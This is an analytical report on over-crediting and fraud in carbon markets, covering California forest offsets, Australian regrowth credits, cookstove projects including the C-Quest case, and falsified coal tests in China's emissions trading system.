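The floor stops owners from claiming that they would have razed everything. In practice it has also become the baseline. Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic over‐crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, found that nearly all owners modelled logging down to the floor or close to it. Their companion article for the non-profit research group CarbonPlan, *Systematic over-crediting of forest offsets* (2021), puts about 90% of projects within 5% of it. For most projects, then, the calculation comes down to

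upfront credits ≈ (measured carbon per acre − common practice) × acres

before deductions for leakage and for a reserve against fire.

A single average can mislead when it covers very different forests. Suppose a region has equal areas of wet forest, which typically holds 120 tonnes of CO2 per acre, and dry forest, which typically holds 60, so the average is 90. (Douglas fir and ponderosa pine in one Californian region come close to these figures.) An owner with 10,000 acres of ordinary wet forest is 30 tonnes an acre above the average and gets 300,000 credits without changing anything. At the late-2020 price of $13.67 a credit, they are worth $4.1 million. The credits imply that this owner would otherwise have cut the forest down to 90 tonnes an acre, although similar forests hold 120 without any credits. An owner with the same acreage who has already logged a wet forest down to 100 tonnes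 an acre still gets 100,000 credits, while one who has built a dry forest up to 80 tonnes, a third more than usual, gets none.

The average of 90 is correct. If every owner had to take part, and those below the average had to pay for the shortfall, the errors would cancel out. But the programme is voluntary, so only owners of wet forest enrol. This adverse selection makes the average a biased baseline, and it can happen without bad intent, since an owner may simply learn that the land qualifies.

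Some sellers looked especially unlikely to log. ProPublica's *The California Air Resources Board Challenges Our Carbon Credits Investigations. We Respond* mentions one, the Massachusetts Audubon Society, a conservation group whose credits went to Californian buyers.

### Recalculating 65 projects

To measure the effect, Badgley and colleagues recalculated the credits using averages for more closely matched forests. Public records had enough detail for 65 projects, which had received 102.1 million upfront credits, about half of the credits California had issued by September 2020. The researchers copied each project's acreage, carbon and tree species from its paperwork. Before recalculating, they checked their method by reproducing the credits CARB had issued, and their results matched almost exactly.

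They then trained a classifier on the Forest Service plots to recognise forest types from their mix of species. For each project, they averaged only the plots of matching types in the same region and used the result to adjust the floor in CARB's formula. They assumed owners would again have modelled logging down to the floor.

Badgley and colleagues estimate that the 65 projects received 30.0 million too many credits, or 29.4% of the total (90% confidence interval 20.1 to 37.8%). The excess credits were worth about $410 million. In one northern Californian project, about half the trees by trunk area are tanoak and a quarter are Douglas fir. Tanoak forests in that region average 192 tonnes an acre, but the official comparison also included ponderosa pine forests, which average 60. The project would have received half as many credits if it had been compared with similar forests.

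A project in New Mexico consists mainly of Douglas fir and ponderosa pine, but the rules let its owner enrol it as pinyon and juniper woodland. The common practice figure for that woodland was zero at the time, so any forest would have exceeded it. The project earned 4.4 million upfront credits, although its carbon was below the average for forests with similar trees. Under the recalculation, it would have earned none.

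Where projects are located is also consistent with adverse selection. California's rules merge three areas into one region called the Southern Cascades. Mixed conifer forests in these areas average 150.5, 120.6 and 100.6 tonnes an acre, and the merged average, which serves as the floor, is 121.8. Most of the region's projects are in the first area, where an average forest starts almost 29 tonnes an acre above the floor. The merger was not supposed to change any area's average by more than 10%, but it lowered the first area's by 19%.

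According to this method, a few projects received too few credits. Several are on the northern Californian coast, where tanoak is now among the most common trees, possibly because loggers took the more valuable redwood and Douglas fir. The classifier compares these projects with other tanoak forests, which hold less carbon than the official redwood and fir average. If the conifers grow back, the official average may be the better comparison.

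The 29.4% covers only one kind of error. An owner who never intended to log can earn credits without changing plans, even when the forest is compared with a perfectly matched average, and Badgley and colleagues did not try to determine which owners would have logged. Their interval reflects only sampling error in the Forest Service plots, not the classifier's mistakes. The classifier's median accuracy score was 0.78, where 1 is perfect.

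### CARB's reply and the new cap rule

The California Air Resources Board (CARB) rejected the findings in *California's Compliance Offset Program* (2021), describing the study as a comparison with an alternative method, not an evaluation of the programme. The board objects that the researchers looked only at common practice and ignored the legal and financial limits on logging that each owner must model. It also says their averages come from fewer plots, have unknown uncertainty, and don't separate productive sites from poor ones.

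Those limits do not seem to have determined the baselines, which weakens the first objection. Where an owner's legal and financial limits prevented heavy logging, the modelled average should be well above the floor, but about nine in ten averages are at the floor or just above it. The smaller samples are a weakness, particularly in Alaska, where plots are sparse. The estimate for one Alaskan project ranges from 8% under-credited to 37% over-credited. For the whole programme, though, the low end of the researchers' range, which accounts for sampling uncertainty, is still 20.5 million excess credits. The point about productive and poor sites is harder to dismiss, because two forests with the same species can hold very different amounts of carbon.

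A later study by the Environmental Defense Fund reached a similar conclusion. The fund's *New Research Shows Opportunity to Improve California Forest Carbon Market* describes the study, published in *Ecological Applications*, which found that part of the programme had overestimated carbon storage in one ecologically diverse region. The fund recommends taking more account of geography and species.

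CARB said in 2021 that it would use the latest science in its next update of the forest rules, some time after 2022. In mid-2026, according to ICAP, CARB was still planning a workshop on updating its crediting rules. By then it had amended the wider trading regulation. The California Forest Carbon Coalition's *Proposed 2026 Amendments to the Cap-and-Invest Regulation* (2026), a letter from landowners with forest projects, lists the main changes affecting them as ownership transfers, monitoring, verification schedules and the treatment of wildfire losses, none of which would fix a badly drawn average.

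The state legislature made a more important change in 2025 by passing AB 1207. For each credit a plant uses, the law removes one allowance from the following year's budget, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Overview of New Updates to Cap And Invest* (2026). If plants use 10 million credits and 3 million of them represent no real reduction, the old rules leave total emissions 3 million tonnes higher than the cap intended. Under the new rule, removing 10 million allowances offsets the plants' extra 10 million tonnes, so bad credits no longer loosen the cap, and the 7 million tonnes of real forest carbon are an additional reduction. The plants bear the cost of the bad credits because they have to share a smaller budget, while the owner of the wet forest still gets paid for doing nothing. The limit on credits was already due to rise in 2026, from 4% to 6% of what a plant owes,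 and ICAP reports that the law keeps it at 6% through 2045.

*Towards more effective nature-based climate solutions in global forests* (2025), a review in *Nature*, proposes going further with a "contribution approach", in which funders pay for forest projects but can't claim that the payments compensate for their own emissions.

### Regrowth in the Australian outback

California's upfront credits are for trees that are already standing, while Australia's biggest source of credits, the "human-induced regeneration" method, covers trees that are supposed to grow. Landholders change how they manage their land, typically by removing livestock, so that native forest can grow back without being planted. The government and large industrial plants buy the credits. The plants must cover any emissions above their limits under the Safeguard Mechanism.

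The method supplied 40% of all Australian credits issued last year and has produced more than 60 million in total, worth A$1.5 to 2 billion, according to *Phantom forests and a carbon price that isn’t* (2026). This opinion piece was published by The Point, a site run by the Australia Institute, a think tank critical of the scheme.

*Non-compliance and under-performance in Australian human-induced regeneration projects*, a paper in *The Rangeland Journal*, explains that the method was originally meant for cleared land. If a farmer cleared a forest and grazing has kept it from returning, removing the livestock may well bring it back. But most projects are in dry rangeland that nobody cleared. Where trees are sparse there, the cause may be a lack of water, which removing livestock won't fix.

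Rain can also make a failed project look successful, because rangeland plants spread in wet years and die back in droughts. Suppose a landholder removes the cattle at the end of a drought, when trees cover 20% of the land, and tree cover reaches 30% after five wet years. A surveyor would correctly report a gain of ten percentage points. But if cover rose from 20% to 28% on a neighbour's land where all the cattle stayed, only about two of the ten points are due to the change in grazing. The other eight would have come anyway, and some may disappear in the next drought, after an industrial facility has used the credits. Macintosh, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *A Regulatory Mirage*, argue that this "boom-and-bust" pattern makes rangelands ill-suited to these credits.

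The test is therefore whether trees spread faster on credited land than on neighbouring land. The comparison is imperfect because the neighbour's land may have different soil or may have taken in cattle that the project removed. But both areas get similar rain, so comparing them removes most of its effect.

### The dispute over the regrowth

Andrew Macintosh of the Australian National University and co-authors applied this test to 182 projects in a peer-reviewed 2024 study. Changes in woody cover on the credited land largely mirrored those on adjacent land. The university's *Forest regeneration projects failing to offset carbon emissions* (2024) calls the projects' effect on tree cover and carbon storage "negligible".

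In a rebuttal in the same journal, *National-scale datasets underestimate vegetation recovery in Australian human-induced native forest regeneration*, Moore, O'Reilly-Nugent and colleagues argue that the national satellite maps behind the study miss much of the recovery. An earlier version, *National-scale datasets systematically underestimate vegetation recovery in Australian carbon farming projects*, lists affiliations with the project developers RegenCo, Climate Friendly and GreenCollar. These companies have an obvious commercial interest, but the objection is reasonable. As in the tropics, a map that misses the same share of young trees on both sides of the project boundary also shrinks the measured difference between them.

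The critics responded with a new study that used sharper images. The Australian Conservation Foundation, a campaign group that wants to ban coal and gas companies from using offsets to meet their legal obligations, released it in November 2026. The foundation's press release, *Invisible forests*, calls the credits a "scam". Eight researchers wrote the study, and three of their organisations, including Macintosh's university, had also worked on the 2024 analysis. The new study is a better measurement, but it is not an independent replication because it comes from much the same critics.

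According to The Point, the researchers compared forest cover on the credited land of 50 projects with cover on neighbouring land. Five of them also each judged 3,000 squares of imagery by eye, with each square covering 11 hectares. Forest cover had risen by six percentage points on the credited land and by half as much on the neighbouring land. In 84% of cases, the assessors saw a decline, no change or only a slight gain.

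The 84% figure groups slight gains with declines, which may make the result look worse than it is, since young regrowth is naturally slight. The forest cover figures are stronger evidence. Forest covered 37% of the credited land in 2025, when the number of credits issued implied 100%. Cover had risen six points to reach 37%, so most of this forest was there before the rise. The researchers have put the imagery online, so the developers can check the judgements square by square.

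The Clean Energy Regulator, which administers the credits, defended them at a Senate hearing in October 2026. The Queenslander's *Forests on the moon* (2026) quotes the regulator's spokesman, Dean Smeulders, as saying, "if the trees don't grow, the credits are not issued". He also said that the regulator had reviewed the claims about regeneration projects, and that the Chubb Review, an official inquiry in 2022, had found the scheme essentially sound. Macintosh told the same hearing that some credited land could never meet its growth targets and compared the projects to regrowing "forests on the moon".

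If the regulator applies it strictly, Smeulders's rule would address the criticism that the trees don't exist. It would not show whether rainfall caused the growth, because trees that grew after a wet year would pass the same check. The official reviews don't settle that question either, because a scheme with many methods can be sound overall even if its largest method is not. The Climate Change Authority's *2026 Review of the Australian Carbon Credit Unit Scheme* (2026) concluded, much as Chubb had, that the scheme was "fundamentally sound" and did not need a major redesign. It recommended examining whether industrial plants should still be able to use credits from projects that commit to storing carbon for only 25 years.

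The government nevertheless wants stronger powers. Argus Media's *Australia advances ACCU integrity reforms bill* (2026) reported in August that a bill to deal with risky crediting methods was advancing. It would let the environment minister stop projects from earning credits under a flawed method, and would tighten eligibility and audits. Karen Hussey, who chairs the committee that reviews the methods, told the Senate hearing that the minister's power would "send chills through the market" and should be a last resort, The Queenslander reports. Environmental groups opposed the bill as too weak. Australian plants, unlike Californian ones, can use as many credits as they like.

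## Cookstove credits: altered surveys and generous assumptions

Anyone can compare satellite images of a forest, as both sides did in Australia, but satellites can't show whether a family in Malawi cooked on its new stove. Credits for efficient stoves therefore depend on what families tell interviewers and on assumptions about fuel and woodland that families can't confirm. Cookstoves allow a rough comparison between lenient rules and false data, because researchers have recalculated the credits of 51 projects and US prosecutors have charged the founder of a large stove company with fraud.

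About 2.4 billion people cook with smoky solid fuels or kerosene. This produces roughly 2% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and contributes to 2 to 3 million early deaths a year, according to *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies* (Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya, 2024). Stove projects had earned about 78.9 million credits by May 2023. Most projects replace an open fire or an inefficient stove with one that burns less wood. Of 992 registered project activities in late 2022, only 43 exclusively offered stoves or fuels clean enough to protect health under the World Health Organization's definition.

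### What goes into the formula

The crediting methods differ in detail, but for stoves the usual credit formula becomes

credits = stoves in use × (baseline fuel × emission factor − project fuel × emission factor)

where both fuel figures are per stove. Developers then adjust the result for "stacking", which means that a family keeps cooking on its old stove alongside the new one, and for leakage. Most of the methods let a developer choose between deducting a flat 5% for leakage, estimating it with a survey, and ignoring it as very low.

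The emission factor contains an assumption that has nothing to do with the stove. A tree that grows back takes up about as much CO2 as the fire released, so burning wood adds CO2 to the air only to the extent that people cut wood faster than it regrows. The share of the wood cut in excess of regrowth is the fraction of non-renewable biomass, or fNRB. It enters the calculation like this:

emission factor = (fNRB × CO2 per unit of energy + other gases per unit of energy) × energy per tonne of fuel

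Suppose that burning a tonne of wood releases 1.7 tonnes of CO2, plus methane and other gases equivalent to 0.2 tonnes of CO2. The emission factor is then 1.73 tonnes of CO2 equivalent per tonne of wood with an fNRB of 90%, and 0.71 with an fNRB of 30%. A stove that saves two tonnes of wood a year earns about 3.5 credits at the higher fNRB and 1.4 at the lower.

Interviewers can't measure fNRB in a household survey because it depends on how fast the woodland around a village regrows, which researchers estimate with models of whole landscapes. Developers in the sample used values that averaged three times those from a model that Robert Bailis and co-authors published in 2015, and 16 times in the most extreme case. These better values had been public for eight years by the time of the study, but every project had used a higher one. The rules also offered a default of 30%, which developers rarely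 chose.

### Asking people about their stoves

The other disputed inputs concern how households use their stoves. In the default survey for AMS-II-G, a CDM method that voluntary projects also use, households report whether they used the new stove in the last week or month. Each "yes" counts as full-time use for the whole crediting period of one to two years, with a discount if the household says it also used the old stove. A family that boiled water on the new stove once last week, and doesn't report using the old one, is therefore counted as having cooked every meal on the new stove for up to two years.

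People also tend to give the answer they think the interviewer wants, which is known as social desirability bias. Here the interviewer works for the company that supplied the stove. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues cite research in which this bias inflated reported stove use up to twofold. Households also struggle to remember a year of cooking or to estimate firewood in kilograms. When the answers set the baseline, a family that wants to seem well off may overstate how much fuel it used to burn, which also helps the developer.

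Gold Standard's main stove method requires a kitchen performance test, in which staff weigh the fuel that a sample of households burns over several days. Weighing the fuel is better than asking households about it, but people may favour the new stove while staff are there. An experiment with unobtrusive sensors found that this effect could account for as much as 53% of the new stove's apparent use. Developers need to repeat the test only every two years, although cooking habits and fuel change with the seasons. The most recent of the five methods, also from Gold Standard, relies on meters or fuel sales records for every household.

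### Recalculating 51 projects

Gill-Wiehl and colleagues chose projects that together accounted for 40% of the credits issued under the five methods and were spread across 25 countries. They first recalculated each project's credits from its own paperwork and left out any project whose figure they couldn't match exactly. Then they replaced the developers' inputs with published values. Where the literature gave a range, they drew values from it at random and repeated the calculation 10,000 times.

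The projects had received 26.7 million credits, and the recalculation supported about 2.9 million. That is an over-crediting ratio of 9.2, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.0 to 11.5. The researchers also corrected one input at a time while leaving the rest as the developers had reported them:

| Input | What the projects used | What the researchers used instead | Over-crediting ratio (95% interval) |
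|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of non-renewable biomass | On average, three times the published values | Values from the 2015 model | 1.7 (1.3–2.1) |
| Wood needed to make charcoal | At least 4.8 kg per kg of charcoal | Emission factors specific to charcoal | 1.5 (1.1–2.0) |
| Fuel consumption | Defaults, surveys or tests | The same, kept within 2–4 megajoules per person per day reaching the pot | 1.4 (1.1–1.7) |
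| Adoption (stoves in use) | 86% | 58% | 1.4 (1.0–1.7) |
| Usage (meals cooked on the new stove) | 98% | 52% | 1.4 (1.1–1.8) |
| Stacking (meals also involving the old stove) | 2% | 68% | 1.1 (0.8–1.4) |
| Rebound (extra cooking because fuel goes further) | Ignored unless staff weighed the fuel | Savings reduced by 22% | 1.0 (0.8–1.3) |
| Emission factors | UN defaults or an assumed fossil fuel | Factors specific to each cooking fuel | 0.6 (0.5–0.8) |
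| All inputs together | | | 9.2 (7.0–11.5) |

The ratio of 0.6 for emission factors means that this input gave the projects too few credits. The CDM's stove methods assume that families would have burned fossil fuels instead of wood, to work around an early UN agreement that prohibited credits for reducing deforestation. This assumption lowers the emission factor, which partly cancels the exaggeration in other inputs. A registry that corrected only the emission factor would therefore increase the total error.

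Multiplying the adoption rate by the usage rate gives the share of all possible cooking that takes place on the new stoves. The developers' plausible-looking survey results give a share of 84% (0.86 × 0.98), which is 2.8 times the 30% (0.58 × 0.52) calculated from figures in the literature.

In the table, however, these two inputs have ratios of only 1.4 each, which multiply to about 2. The product is lower because the table pools all projects, and the researchers applied the full usage correction only where developers had relied on surveys. For most projects with kitchen tests, they accepted the weighed fuel and cut usage by a random amount between zero and 53%. They made no usage correction for metered stoves. For firewood stoves under AMS-II-G, which uses surveys, the ratios are about 1.4 for adoption and 2.0 for usage, which multiply to the full 2.8.

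The eight ratios in the table multiply to about 4.6, half of 9.2. Rounding accounts for part of the difference. Another likely reason is that different projects have different faults. For example, two projects might each have 100 credits, one having quadrupled its credits by overstating its fNRB and the other by overstating its charcoal conversion. Correcting either fault alone leaves 125 of the 200 credits, a ratio of 1.6. Correcting both leaves 50 credits, a ratio of 4, whereas multiplying the two separate ratios gives less than 2.6. Each single correction looks small because the other project's excess credits are still in the total.

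The results also vary with the method. Firewood projects have a ratio of 23.5 under AMS-II-G and 8.9 under Gold Standard's method with kitchen tests. Both intervals start at zero and overlap heavily, so the ranking is uncertain, though a lower ratio with kitchen tests makes sense. Projects that replace wood or charcoal with ethanol have a ratio of 5.4.

Metered stoves that burn wood pellets have the lowest over-crediting ratio, 1.5, with an interval of 0.6 to 2.4, so they may not be over-credited at all. But the three projects behind this result had not yet earned any credits when the researchers chose them, so the estimate relies on the developers' forecasts. It also assumes that the meters and sales records are right. The ratio therefore reflects the error that would remain, mostly from fNRB and rebound, if families used the stoves as the developers expect.

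### How far to trust the recalculation

A developer could fairly object that the households in the literature belong to other projects. The researchers chose studies of very similar stove projects, with repeated surveys, photographs or sensors, and interviewers who had no tie to the project. Even so, those studies range from 40 to 92% for adoption and from 16 to 85% for usage. Households in a project at the top of both ranges would do 78% of possible cooking on the new stoves, not far below the 84% that developers reported, so an unusually good project may have reported its stove use accurately. But the literature doesn't support an average of 84% across the whole sample.

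The study also treats adoption and usage as unrelated, though households in a project with good stoves are probably more likely both to keep them and to cook on them often. If so, the true average is somewhat higher than 30%, and the excess is somewhat smaller. Two of the three researchers had previously argued that carbon markets should pay only for clean stoves, and the low figure for metered pellets supports that position. The data and code are public, so a developer who disagrees with an input can change it and rerun the calculation.

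Other choices probably make the 9.2 estimate too low. The researchers made little or no correction for additionality and leakage because they judged that too little research exists on either.

The rules had begun to change before the study came out. In 2017 Gold Standard began capping the adoption rate that developers could claim from surveys, with a lower cap for less rigorous surveys. In 2022 the CDM's technical panel raised the assumed efficiency of a traditional wood fire from 10% to 15%, which lowers the calculated wood savings of a 30% efficient stove from two-thirds to half. The panel also cut the default amount of wood needed to make a kilogram of charcoal from six kilograms to four, and the CDM's old, inflated fNRB defaults have expired. Developers could still calculate their own fNRB with a CDM tool, but it also overstated the value. Changes like these aren't retroactive, and most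 of the credits on the market, including those still for sale at the time of the study, came from older versions of the rules.

### C-Quest Capital

A developer who followed the rules could have produced every exaggeration described so far. The case of C-Quest Capital involves alleged rule-breaking. Kenneth Newcombe founded the Washington-based company in 2008, after setting up a carbon fund at the World Bank and running the carbon desk at Goldman Sachs, according to the reddmonitor blog post *C-Quest files for bankruptcy*. The company became one of the largest stove developers in the world, and Channel 4 News (2024) names BP and Shell among the buyers of its credits.

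On 2 October 2024, prosecutors unsealed an indictment against Newcombe and Tridip Goswami, who had led the company's carbon accounting team. The CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, sued Newcombe the same day. The CFTC's actions over C-Quest were the first US cases against fraud in voluntary carbon credits, according to the law firm Bracewell's *CFTC DOJ and SEC Announce Landmark Prosecutions Alleging Fraud* (2025). Newcombe denies the charges, and no court has ruled on them.

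In *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme* (2024), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that in August 2021 surveys of two stove projects in Malawi and two in Zambia pointed to about half the emission reductions that C-Quest had expected. Newcombe allegedly wrote that this was "a disaster for us". After the executives had discussed other solutions by email, Goswami allegedly told them that the only option left was "to 'revise' the survey results". According to the indictment, they then agreed to change the numbers and found somebody outside the company to fill in false survey forms to match.

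According to the indictment, a second problem began in 2020, when Newcombe set out to expand quickly. Some of the company's local partners allegedly installed stoves badly, or in suburbs, where targets were easier to meet than in the countryside, and some reported stoves they had never installed. Credits are calculated partly from the number of working stoves, which the company estimated by checking a small sample of homes. When staff found a missing or broken stove in the sample, they allegedly rebuilt or repaired it and recorded it as working. According to the CFTC's complaint, they also left out some unfavourable results.

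A small sample makes this kind of repair very profitable. Suppose a company has installed 100,000 stoves and its staff check 200, of which 60 are broken. The company should report 70,000 working stoves. If the staff mend the 60 before recording the results, the company earns credits for all 100,000, although about 30,000 are still broken. Each repair adds 500 stoves to the count. A verifier who later visited the same 200 homes would find working stoves and have little reason to doubt the report.

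The CFTC also alleges that staff altered data to reach a target, a practice they sometimes called "managing" the data. In September 2022, a project's surveys led to a low estimate of emission reductions. Newcombe allegedly gave an employee a higher figure for credits per household, and the employee replied that reaching it would mean altering the data. Staff then allegedly altered the data, and Newcombe confirmed that the new result was high enough. In November 2023, he signed a statement that the information for this project was true.

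During the years covered by the complaint, Newcombe also sat on the board of Verra, the registry that issued the credits and relied on signed statements from developers like him. The complaint doesn't name the registry, and the CFTC doesn't allege that he used his seat to get credits approved.

### Who found it

Newcombe left C-Quest in February 2024, and in June the new management announced that it had uncovered wrongdoing by him. The U.S. Attorney's Office decided not to charge the company, partly because it had reported the conduct before prosecutors or the public knew of it. C-Quest had also dismissed the employees involved and agreed to cancel as many credits as it had wrongly obtained. Channel 4 News, however, presents the charges as following its own investigation. In both accounts, someone other than a verifier or the registry caught the false data first.

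Newcombe, the former chief executive, called the allegations part of an investor's plot to seize control of the company, according to Carbon Pulse's *Former CQC boss Newcombe denies wrongdoing allegations* (2024). The investor, Vision Ridge Partners, did take control, and its founder also controls the company that took over many of the stoves. That gives Vision Ridge a motive to blame Newcombe, but it doesn't easily explain why Jason Steele, the chief operating officer, pleaded guilty to three counts of conspiracy. In the CFTC's *Release Number 8994-24*, Steele also admits intentionally taking part in giving false information to a registry and outside reviewers. Defendants who cooperate with prosecutors, as Steele is doing, usually hope for a lighter sentence, and his plea doesn't prove what Newcombe knew, but it is strong evidence that somebody falsified the data.

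Verra began reviewing C-Quest's stove projects in June 2024. After finishing 22 of 26 reviews, it concluded that it had issued 5,004,915 credits too many, and it cancelled that number at C-Quest's request. The excess was nearly a third of the about 15.8 million credits the 22 projects had received. Two projects in Malawi account for two-thirds of the excess. Verra cut their emission reductions to 53% and 54% of what C-Quest had claimed, which fits the prosecutors' description of surveys showing about half the expected level. Verra made smaller cuts for two projects in Zambia, to 69% and 85% of the claimed reductions.

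By Verra's count, the 22 projects received about 1.5 times the correct number of credits, compared with nine times in Gill-Wiehl's sample. The comparison is loose because the projects are different and because Gill-Wiehl and colleagues replaced survey results without asking whether they had been falsified. Undiscovered falsification could explain some of their ninefold excess. But Verra's "correct" number is what a developer should have received under the crediting rules, using any fNRB and survey method those rules allowed. If the 10.8 million credits that survived the review were as inflated as those in the study, they would represent only about 1.2 million tonnes.

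In September 2024, as reddmonitor reports, journalists from The Washington Post visited hundreds of homes that had received C-Quest stoves and found hardly anybody still using them. Rain had damaged the clay-and-metal stoves, so some families moved them indoors, where they breathed in more smoke than they had when cooking outside. The homes were not a statistical sample, so the visits can't establish an adoption rate, but they are hard to reconcile with a rate anywhere near 86%.

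### Bankruptcy and a stalled trial

C-Quest filed for bankruptcy in February 2025. It chose liquidation and listed liabilities of between $100 million and $500 million (Archer, 2025, *Carbon Project Investor C-Quest Hits Ch. 7*). Its successor, Bridge Carbon, had already taken on 1.5 million stoves, which it describes as the high-quality, working part of the portfolio.

Bridge Carbon plans a project for 170,000 households in Laos under VM0050, a newer Verra method for stoves, and expects it to save 2.7 million tonnes over ten years, according to Carbon Pulse's *CP Daily News Ticker* (2025). That is about 1.6 tonnes per household a year. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues' estimates of savings per stove-day work out to roughly 0.4 tonnes a year for improved firewood stoves and 2.6 tonnes for metered pellet stoves. The forecast could be reasonable if the households switch to a much cleaner fuel, but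 it looks high if they get better wood stoves.

The criminal case has made little progress. In December 2024 the judge postponed the trial because Newcombe was being treated for cancer, according to Carbon Pulse's *Poor health of former CQC executive Newcombe delays US fraud trial* (2024). In August 2025 the judge declined the government's request to speed up the case, according to Quantum Commodity Intelligence's *Judge declines US govt. request to speed up C-Quest case* (2025). In May 2026 the Climate Litigation Database's entry for *United States v. Newcombe* (2024) still listed nothing later than the indictment.

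### The first Paris Agreement credits

In February 2026 the UN approved the first credits under the Paris Agreement's crediting mechanism, which its officials had promoted as having robust standards and strong safeguards. The credits came from a stove project in Myanmar run by South Korea's Climate Change Foundation (also called the Climate Change Center). The project has issued credits for nearly 650,000 tonnes, mostly for South Korean companies, according to The Straits Times' *UN-approved carbon credit project in Myanmar under fire* (2026).

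Much of the criticism concerns politics. Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, and the project kept working with government departments. Global Forest Coalition's *Carbon Credits Under Fire* (2026), a summary of a report by five campaign and research groups, objects to this cooperation and questions how the project monitors and verifies its stoves. The foundation replies that the project began in 2018 under a civilian government, that it can't operate without the departments, and that working with them does not amount to endorsing the country's leaders. It adds that the money spent in Myanmar went on making, distributing and monitoring stoves.

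The civil war has also made the stoves hard to check. Independent auditors have at times had to rely on a handful of Zoom interviews. The foundation says it is confident in its local staff's monitoring and points out that the UN approved remote audits. Both points may be true, but a remote auditor still depends on the staff whose work the audit is supposed to test.

A handful of interviews also can't distinguish high adoption from mediocre adoption. If true adoption were 86%, there would be about a 47% chance that five randomly chosen households would all report using the stove. At the 58% found in the literature, the chance would be about 7%, or about 20% with only three calls. These odds assume that the auditor, not the project's staff, picks the households and that everyone answers truthfully. Such calls might expose a project that had invented its stoves, but they would be unlikely to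 reveal that a real project had overstated their use by half.

None of this shows that the Myanmar project is over-credited, and nobody has published a recalculation of its credits like Gill-Wiehl's. Some buyers have left anyway. Korea Electric Power Corporation, a large utility, decided against further projects, citing the political risk since the coup. In September 2026 Verra paused all its projects in Myanmar because of sanctions and the government's international standing, though this does not affect the UN-approved stoves. The UN body that supervises the new credits will consider the complaints about the project in February 2027.

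## Falsified coal tests in China's emissions trading system

Chinese inspectors found forged coal tests in the first round of the national emissions trading system, which opened in July 2021. This happened even though a power station's emissions should be easier to check than those from household cooking. The station weighs the coal on its way to the boiler, a laboratory can measure the carbon in a sample, and nobody has to estimate what emissions would have been otherwise.

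The system then covered only power plants, which emit about 40% of the country's CO2. Each plant receives free allowances at a benchmark rate per megawatt-hour of electricity it supplies. A plant can therefore gain either by burning coal more efficiently or by reporting that its coal contains less carbon.

### The default for untested coal

Plants calculate their emissions from coal like this:

emissions = coal burned × carbon content × share oxidised × 44/12

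Carbon content means tonnes of carbon per tonne of coal. A little of that carbon stays unburned in the ash, so plants count 99% of it as oxidised. The last factor, 44/12, converts tonnes of carbon into tonnes of CO2. It is the weight of a CO2 molecule divided by the weight of its carbon atom.

The environment ministry's 2021 guideline for power plants, *企业温室气体排放核算方法与报告指南 发电设施*, calculates the carbon in a tonne of coal by multiplying the coal's heat value, in gigajoules (GJ) per tonne, by its carbon content per GJ. It gives priority to daily tests of the heat value. Measuring carbon requires a separate laboratory test, usually on a blend of the month's daily samples. A plant without a valid carbon test for a month had to assume 0.03356 tonnes of carbon per GJ, whatever coal it had burned.

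This default is higher than the actual carbon content per unit of heat of most coal. Three engineers at a power company in Henan province, 司, 宋 and 司 (2026), measured averages from 0.02646 for good long-flame coal to 0.03018 for cheap, high-ash coal in *不同煤种单位热值碳含量差异及其在煤电企业掺配降碳中的应用研究*. The default exceeds these values by 27% and 11%.

The high default guards against adverse selection. If the default were average, only plants with low-carbon coal would test, and the reported total would be too low. A punitive default makes testing worthwhile for nearly every plant. Plants that test also have a reason to buy or blend coal with less carbon, which lowers real emissions. As a further safeguard, the guideline barred plants that had started testing from returning to the default in later years.

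Suppose a plant burns 1 million tonnes of coal with 20 GJ per tonne and a true carbon value of 0.028. If it converts 40% of the heat to electricity, it generates 2.22 million megawatt-hours. The benchmark for ordinary coal units above 300 megawatts was 0.877 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour in 2019 and 2020 (S&P Global, 2022). The plant therefore receives about 1,949,000 allowances. The opening price was 48 yuan ($7.4) per allowance, according to *In-depth Q&A* (Liu, 2021).

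| Carbon value reported (tonnes per GJ) | Emissions (tonnes of CO2) | Allowances | Value at 48 yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03356 (default, no test) | 2,436,000 | 488,000 short | 23.4 million yuan to pay |
| 0.0280 (honest test) | 2,033,000 | 84,000 short | 4.0 million yuan to pay |
| 0.0265 (false test) | 1,924,000 | 25,000 spare | 1.2 million yuan to earn |

Testing its coal honestly saves this plant 19.4 million yuan, or about $3 million. Falsely lowering the result by a further 5% is worth another 5.2 million yuan and turns the plant from a buyer of allowances into a seller.

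### Forged reports and substitute coal

An early case became public in July 2021, the week before trading began. Inner Mongolia Ordos High-Tech Materials had given its verifier tampered reports, according to Chen and Li's *Regulating Emissions Data Quality, Cost, and Intergovernmental Relations*. The local environmental authority ordered the company to go through all the tests again and supply accurate data. Chen and Li note that no fine appears in the published account.

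From October to December 2021 the ministry sent out 31 teams, which examined every step from coal sampling to the finished report. On 14 March 2022 it named four firms, two that had helped produce the data and two that were supposed to have checked it.

Zhongtan Nengtou, a Beijing consultancy, advised plants and compiled their emissions reports. The ministry found that the firm had tampered with test reports, including those of the Ordos company, according to a March article by S&P Global (2022). Some of the firm's projects had several sets of production figures and coal tests with different values. It promised clients in its contracts that their allowances could go from a loss to a profit, which corresponds to moving from the first or second row of the table to the third.

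The Liaoning Dongmei institute, a testing laboratory, issued monthly carbon reports for plants that had delivered their samples all at once, and it changed the sampling and testing dates to fit. Hou (2022) describes the same practice at Zhongtan Nengtou in *Monitoring companies slammed for enabling false carbon emission reports*, an article in the state-run China Daily.

The market's timetable made the false dates necessary. Trading opened in mid-2021, but plants had to surrender allowances for their 2019 and 2020 emissions. To avoid the default value for March 2019, a plant needed a test of coal it had burned that month, and some plants had kept no samples. Even the 2021 guideline required them to store samples for only one year. Zhongtan Nengtou knew that the samples were missing and told its clients to prepare fake ones. A plant could, for instance, fill 24 bags from its current stockpile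 and label each with a different month. The laboratory would then test real coal, perhaps accurately, but not the coal the plant had burned in those months. If the reports had carried the true dates, any verifier would have seen that two years of samples had reached the laboratory together.

The two verifiers were SinoCarbon, one of the better-known firms in the field, and Qingdao Xinuo. The people who signed SinoCarbon's verification reports had not done the verification. Qingdao Xinuo's staff mainly "walked around" the sites and took photographs, and the firm reported checking original coal records at plants that had none. The ministry accused both firms of ignoring obviously false test reports.

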